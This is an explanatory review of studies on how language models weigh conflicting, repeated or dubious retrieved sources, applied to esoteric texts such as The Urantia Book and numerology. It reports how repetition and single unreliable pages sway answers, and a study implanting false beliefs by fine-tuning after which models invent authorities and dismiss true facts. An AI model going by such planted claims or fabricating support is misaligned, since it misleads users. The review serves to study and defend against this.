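Without instructions about which papers to trust, a model has to weigh its documents itself. *Whose Facts Win?* tested how 13 open models do this with invented facts. Each prompt contained two tables about the same fictional person, building or organisation. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a nationality, and the model had to choose one version. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the model's answer probabilities changed.

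All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Most ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, followed by private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers.

Repetition reversed the models' preference for government sources over social media users. When a social media user's table appeared twice and the conflicting government table once, every model favoured the social media version. The average shift was 30 percentage points, even though the second copy came from the same user and added no information. Identical tables from two different users produced a similar shift of 34 points. But when a single table named both users as its source, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government table. Repeating the text therefore had much more effect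 than adding a second user as a source.

Repetition had a more consistent effect here than on the truth ratings of repeated posts, where only some models changed their answers. The two versions of each invented fact were equally plausible, so the models had little basis besides repetition for choosing between them. A fringe claim would often conflict with what a model has already learned, and the experiment doesn't show whether two copies of the claim would outweigh that.

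This result is a reason to remove duplicates from a collection of esoteric texts before searching it, and ideally believers' retellings too. Telling the models to consider each source's credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

The models also chose between the tables when they had no good reason to. In another version, they could answer "Can't be answered", which was the sensible reply when neither table had a source. OLMo-2 32B gave that option a probability of 0.2%, and most other models gave it less than 50%.

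### When only believers have written about a subject

There may be no document that contradicts an obscure doctrine. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), a test of media literacy, covered a similar situation. It used generated documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters, written in the style of various websites and labelled with web addresses. In one task, the model had to answer a factual question, such as how large an agency's budget was, when the only relevant document was untrustworthy. The prompt included instructions to ignore doubtful sources and to answer "I don't know" if there was no reliable one.

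In a second task, the prompt also contained a reliable document with a slightly different figure. In a third, the model wrote a factual summary from one reliable and one unreliable document. The reliable document was an article in the style of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The table shows error rates in percent for the least trustworthy kind of document, a rambling, conspiratorial text with no named source.

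| Model | Dubious document alone | Beside a reliable article | In a summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2 | 32.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 11.2 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 99.7 | 2.7 | 26.8 |
| o3 | 100.0 | 1.8 | 42.2 |

OpenAI's o3 always repeated the dubious document when it was the only one available, but almost never when there was a better one, so it could evidently tell the two apart. All the models could identify the more trustworthy sources when asked directly, but they didn't consistently act on this. Gemini's plan for one summary included a note that fan fiction is not a factual source, yet the finished summary named a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

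The first column overstates the problem in one respect, because anything except abstention counted as an error. A model that answered "according to an unattributed document, $9 billion" would presumably have failed, even though that would be a good answer to a question about an esoteric text. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may abstain more often.

The improvement in the second column may not carry over to channelled texts. Ahdritz and Kleiman's reliable articles gave a different figure for the same question, so the conflict was obvious. No encyclopaedia gives a different age at which Thought Adjusters arrive. An operator could add a general article on *The Urantia Book* to the collection, but the model would have to infer that doubts about the book's origin apply to this detail too.

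### Real pages about health

Zhang and colleagues assembled 920 pairs of real web pages on 81 health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. In each pair, one page supported the answer that experts had drawn from scientific evidence, and the other opposed it. The models answered yes or no when given no page, one page or both.

Developers made the two Meditron3 models in the table below by fine-tuning the general model listed above them on medical material. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

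| Model | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page | Correct, then incorrect | Incorrect, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 76.7 | 54.7 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8 | 87.6 | 41.5 | 70.2 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |

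The right answer was "no" in 73.5% of cases, so always answering "no" would beat several of these scores. Still, retrieval raised GPT-4o's accuracy when the retrieved page was correct and lowered it when the page was wrong. When both pages were present, their order changed GPT-4o's score by 13 points.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that medical fine-tuning helps a model use correct pages and resist incorrect ones. Their results support the first claim but are mixed on the second. With incorrect pages, the fine-tuned version of Llama did much better than the original, but the fine-tuned version of Qwen did much worse.

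The prompts that included pages told the models to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge". A model that followed this instruction would repeat the claim on an incorrect page, and the benchmark would count that as an error. The scores don't separate accurate reporting from being misled, so they are not a clean measure of whether models resist incorrect pages. A question about a channelled book would have the same ambiguity unless the prompt made clear whether the user wanted the book's teaching or the model's assessment.

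### Memory against the prompt

When retrieved text conflicts with what a model learned in training, whether the model follows the text depends partly on how well it learned the fact. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, studied such conflicts in 31 open models. In a typical prompt, they told the model that the capital of Poland is London and then asked it for the capital. They also tested facts about athletes, authors, companies and languages.

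Larger models generally relied more on memory. Seventeen of the 31 models also relied on memory clearly more often for frequently mentioned countries, but frequency made no difference in the largest, Qwen3-32B. Its training data may have mentioned even rare countries often enough for the model to learn them well.

Small changes to the prompt mattered at least as much:

| Change to the prompt | Effect |
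|---|---|
| State the false capital twice instead of once | Models in the Pythia family chose it over the true one in 85 to 97% of cases |
| Replace the false sentence with a fluent passage that elaborates on it | All 31 models gave the false answer more often, by a median of 19 percentage points |
| Replace the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" | Qwen3-14B's share of remembered answers rose from 0% to 95% |

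The last result shows that a model doesn't have a fixed tendency to rely on its memory or its prompt. The models in the experiment all received raw text without the usual chat format, so a finished assistant might respond more consistently.

A model may follow the prompt because it has no memory of the correct answer. Several small models named none of the book authors correctly even without a false statement in the prompt. Many models probably can't recall the age at which Thought Adjusters arrive either. Pseudo-physics more often contradicts something a model has learned well, so the model is more likely to answer from memory. But retrieved pages are usually fluent and detailed, and several may repeat the same claim. Models tended to follow the prompt over their memory under these conditions.

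### The effect on confidence

The results so far concern which answer a model gives, not how confident it is. According to *NOVA* (2026), calibration has the same goal with or without retrieval, but a model's stated confidence must also account for the uncertainty that retrieval adds.

For esoteric texts, the meaning of a calibration score depends on what the answer key counts as right. If the key comes from the retrieved books, a perfect score means the model is calibrated about what the books teach. A model could be 99% confident about the age at which The Urantia Book says Thought Adjusters arrive, and earn full marks, but the score wouldn't measure how likely the model thinks it is that Thought Adjusters exist.

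Retrieval can greatly improve calibration when the retrieved text includes the right passage. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that a single helpful passage among nine unhelpful ones made a model extremely well calibrated and, if anything, slightly underconfident on most kinds of question. With ten unhelpful passages, accuracy generally fell and the confidence values became more scattered.

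A misleading passage is more dangerous than an unhelpful one because it supplies an answer. Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities that two of the models they studied assigned to their own answers. Llama-3.1-8B usually assigned a probability close to 100%, whether the retrieved page was correct, incorrect or contradicted by another. Meditron3-8B became more confident with correct pages and less confident with incorrect ones. When asked whether mobile phones cause cancer, both models initially answered "no" with a probability a little over 70%. After an incorrect page, Meditron3-8B still answered "no", but its probability fell to 59%, while Llama switched to "yes" at 87%. In this case, fine-tuning made the model's confidence more sensitive to the quality of the retrieved pages.

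*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) comes close to a direct comparison. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, scientists label their findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers removed the labels from 300 statements in these reports and asked models to restore them. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

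| Method | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| People without expertise in climate science | 36.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| RoBERTa-Large, a small model fine-tuned on 7,794 labelled statements | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |

Web search performed best by a wide margin, and giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more time to reason made it more overconfident. But the reports are online, and each sentence ends with its label in brackets, so the search probably often found the very sentence in question. In those cases, the model looked up the experts' confidence instead of estimating it. The comparison is also uneven because RoBERTa-Large is much smaller than Gemini.

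Looking up the experts' verdict works well for a user, but no panel of scientists has graded the doctrines of numerology, let alone those of *The Urantia Book*. The curator of a collection of such texts could commission short assessments and store them with the books. For pseudo-physics, an assessor might report how closely a formula fits, how many free choices its author had and whether it predicted anything new. For an untestable doctrine, the assessor could only explain why no test is possible.

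Fine-tuning can make a model's confidence more accurate by teaching it how often it tends to be right on a kind of question, as in the experiment that trained Qwen3-4B on correct answers. Retrieval instead supplies evidence about the particular claim. The studies used different questions and measures, so we can't tell from their figures which helps more.

### Beliefs in the prompt and beliefs in the weights

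*Believe It or Not*, the study that implanted false claims through synthetic document fine-tuning, also tried to implant them by prompting. A language model wrote 20 prompts that argued for each claim as convincingly as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one. (A third method, which edits the weights that store a particular fact, worked poorly.)

Prompting worked about as well as fine-tuning when nobody questioned the claim, even in related tasks such as writing code. But the prompted models largely stopped believing the claim under challenges that left most fine-tuned beliefs intact.

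One of those challenges, the instruction to rely on common sense, was a harder test for prompting because it told the model to answer from what it believed, not from what it had been taught. For a prompted model, that amounts to permission to ignore the prompt. The debate with another model is a fairer comparison, and the prompted models often gave up the claim there too.

Slocum and colleagues were looking for deep belief, so they count this as a weakness of prompting, but it is an advantage for someone who wants calibrated answers about numerology. A model can use a numerology manual to work out a reading and still give its own assessment when the user asks for one. The study used standing instructions to argue for a claim, whereas retrieval inserts passages from named documents. Retrieved passages would probably produce even shallower belief, though the study didn't test them.

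Prompting also makes it easier for a model to name the source of a claim. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* placed false facts in a marked section of the prompt and recorded whether Qwen3-8B followed them and whether it mentioned the prompt as its source. In tests that required using a fact in another task, the unmodified model almost always named the prompt when it followed the fact. In a simpler test on 80 facts, it followed the prompt in 30% of its answers, and in 8% of its answers it did so without naming the prompt. Mentions in the model's reasoning also counted, so a user who sees only the final reply might find fewer.

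After fine-tuning, a model tends to stop attributing a claim to its source. A model trained to adopt such false facts often stated them as its own knowledge, invented authorities to support them and dismissed the true version as outdated. When the prompt included a false fact, the unmodified model's activations contained more signs of words such as "false" and "wrong". Those signs were largely gone in a model fine-tuned on the same fact. If this holds for esoteric claims, a model that reads a doctrine in its prompt keeps access to its earlier assessment, which deep fine-tuning may replace.

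Fine-tuning on a single false fact also weakened the model's ability to tell real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, and from newly invented ones. This matters for a publisher who wants a model to learn a channelled book full of coined names.

### Bad collections and how to repair them

It takes far fewer documents to corrupt a model's answers through retrieval than through fine-tuning. In the media literacy test, a single dubious page was enough to determine most models' answers, while synthetic document fine-tuning typically needed thousands of documents to implant one claim.

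A retrieval system is also much easier to repair than a fine-tuned model. An operator who finds a fabricated quotation in a numerology collection can delete the page, and later answers will no longer draw on it. The system can record which passages it inserted, so the operator can trace a bad answer to its source. A fine-tuned model has no such record, and a warning in the prompt does little, so the operator has to go back to the earlier weights or train the model again.

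These advantages depend on controlling the collection. An assistant that searches the live web draws on pages that anyone can write, copy and change. If an operator hides the collection, as in the viXra experiment, users lose the main benefit of retrieval, which is being able to check the source.

### Using both

A system can use retrieval to supply the doctrines and fine-tuning to teach the model how to handle the retrieved documents. This avoids much of the risk of implanting a doctrine, because the training text doesn't assert any.

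*Whose Facts Win?* tested a version of this idea by training Gemma-3-4B to answer a prompt with a repeated table the way the original model answered it without the repetition. The training data consisted of 1,500 pairs of conflicting tables attributed to newspapers and individuals. The test used tables attributed to government agencies and social media users, and its prompts also included an instruction to consider how credible each source was.

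When an unattributed table appeared twice and the government's table once, repetition shifted the original model's answers by 45.9 percentage points. After training, the shift was 9.6 points. The model's preference for the government source fell only from 29.6 to 21.5 points. All the facts were invented, and the model chose between two answers, so the method still needs testing on long passages and disputed claims.

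The same combination gave more mixed results in the medical models. Fine-tuning on reliable medical literature helped both versions of Meditron3 use correct pages, but it made only one of them harder to mislead. Channelled texts have no obvious equivalent of that literature, because there is no body of tested results to train on. Training on ordinary physics might well help with pseudo-physics.

Retrieval also allows a check that fine-tuning on the texts doesn't. A system can ask the model for the probability of a claim twice, once with the retrieved passages and once in a new conversation without them. If the model gives "people called Mark are unusually introspective" 3% without the passages and 40% after reading five numerology websites, the websites have raised its estimate without providing evidence. The system can then use the passages to report what numerologists teach and the 3% to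 answer whether the claim is true. If the passages describe a study of several thousand people, the estimate made with them deserves more weight, so someone has to judge whether the passages contain evidence.
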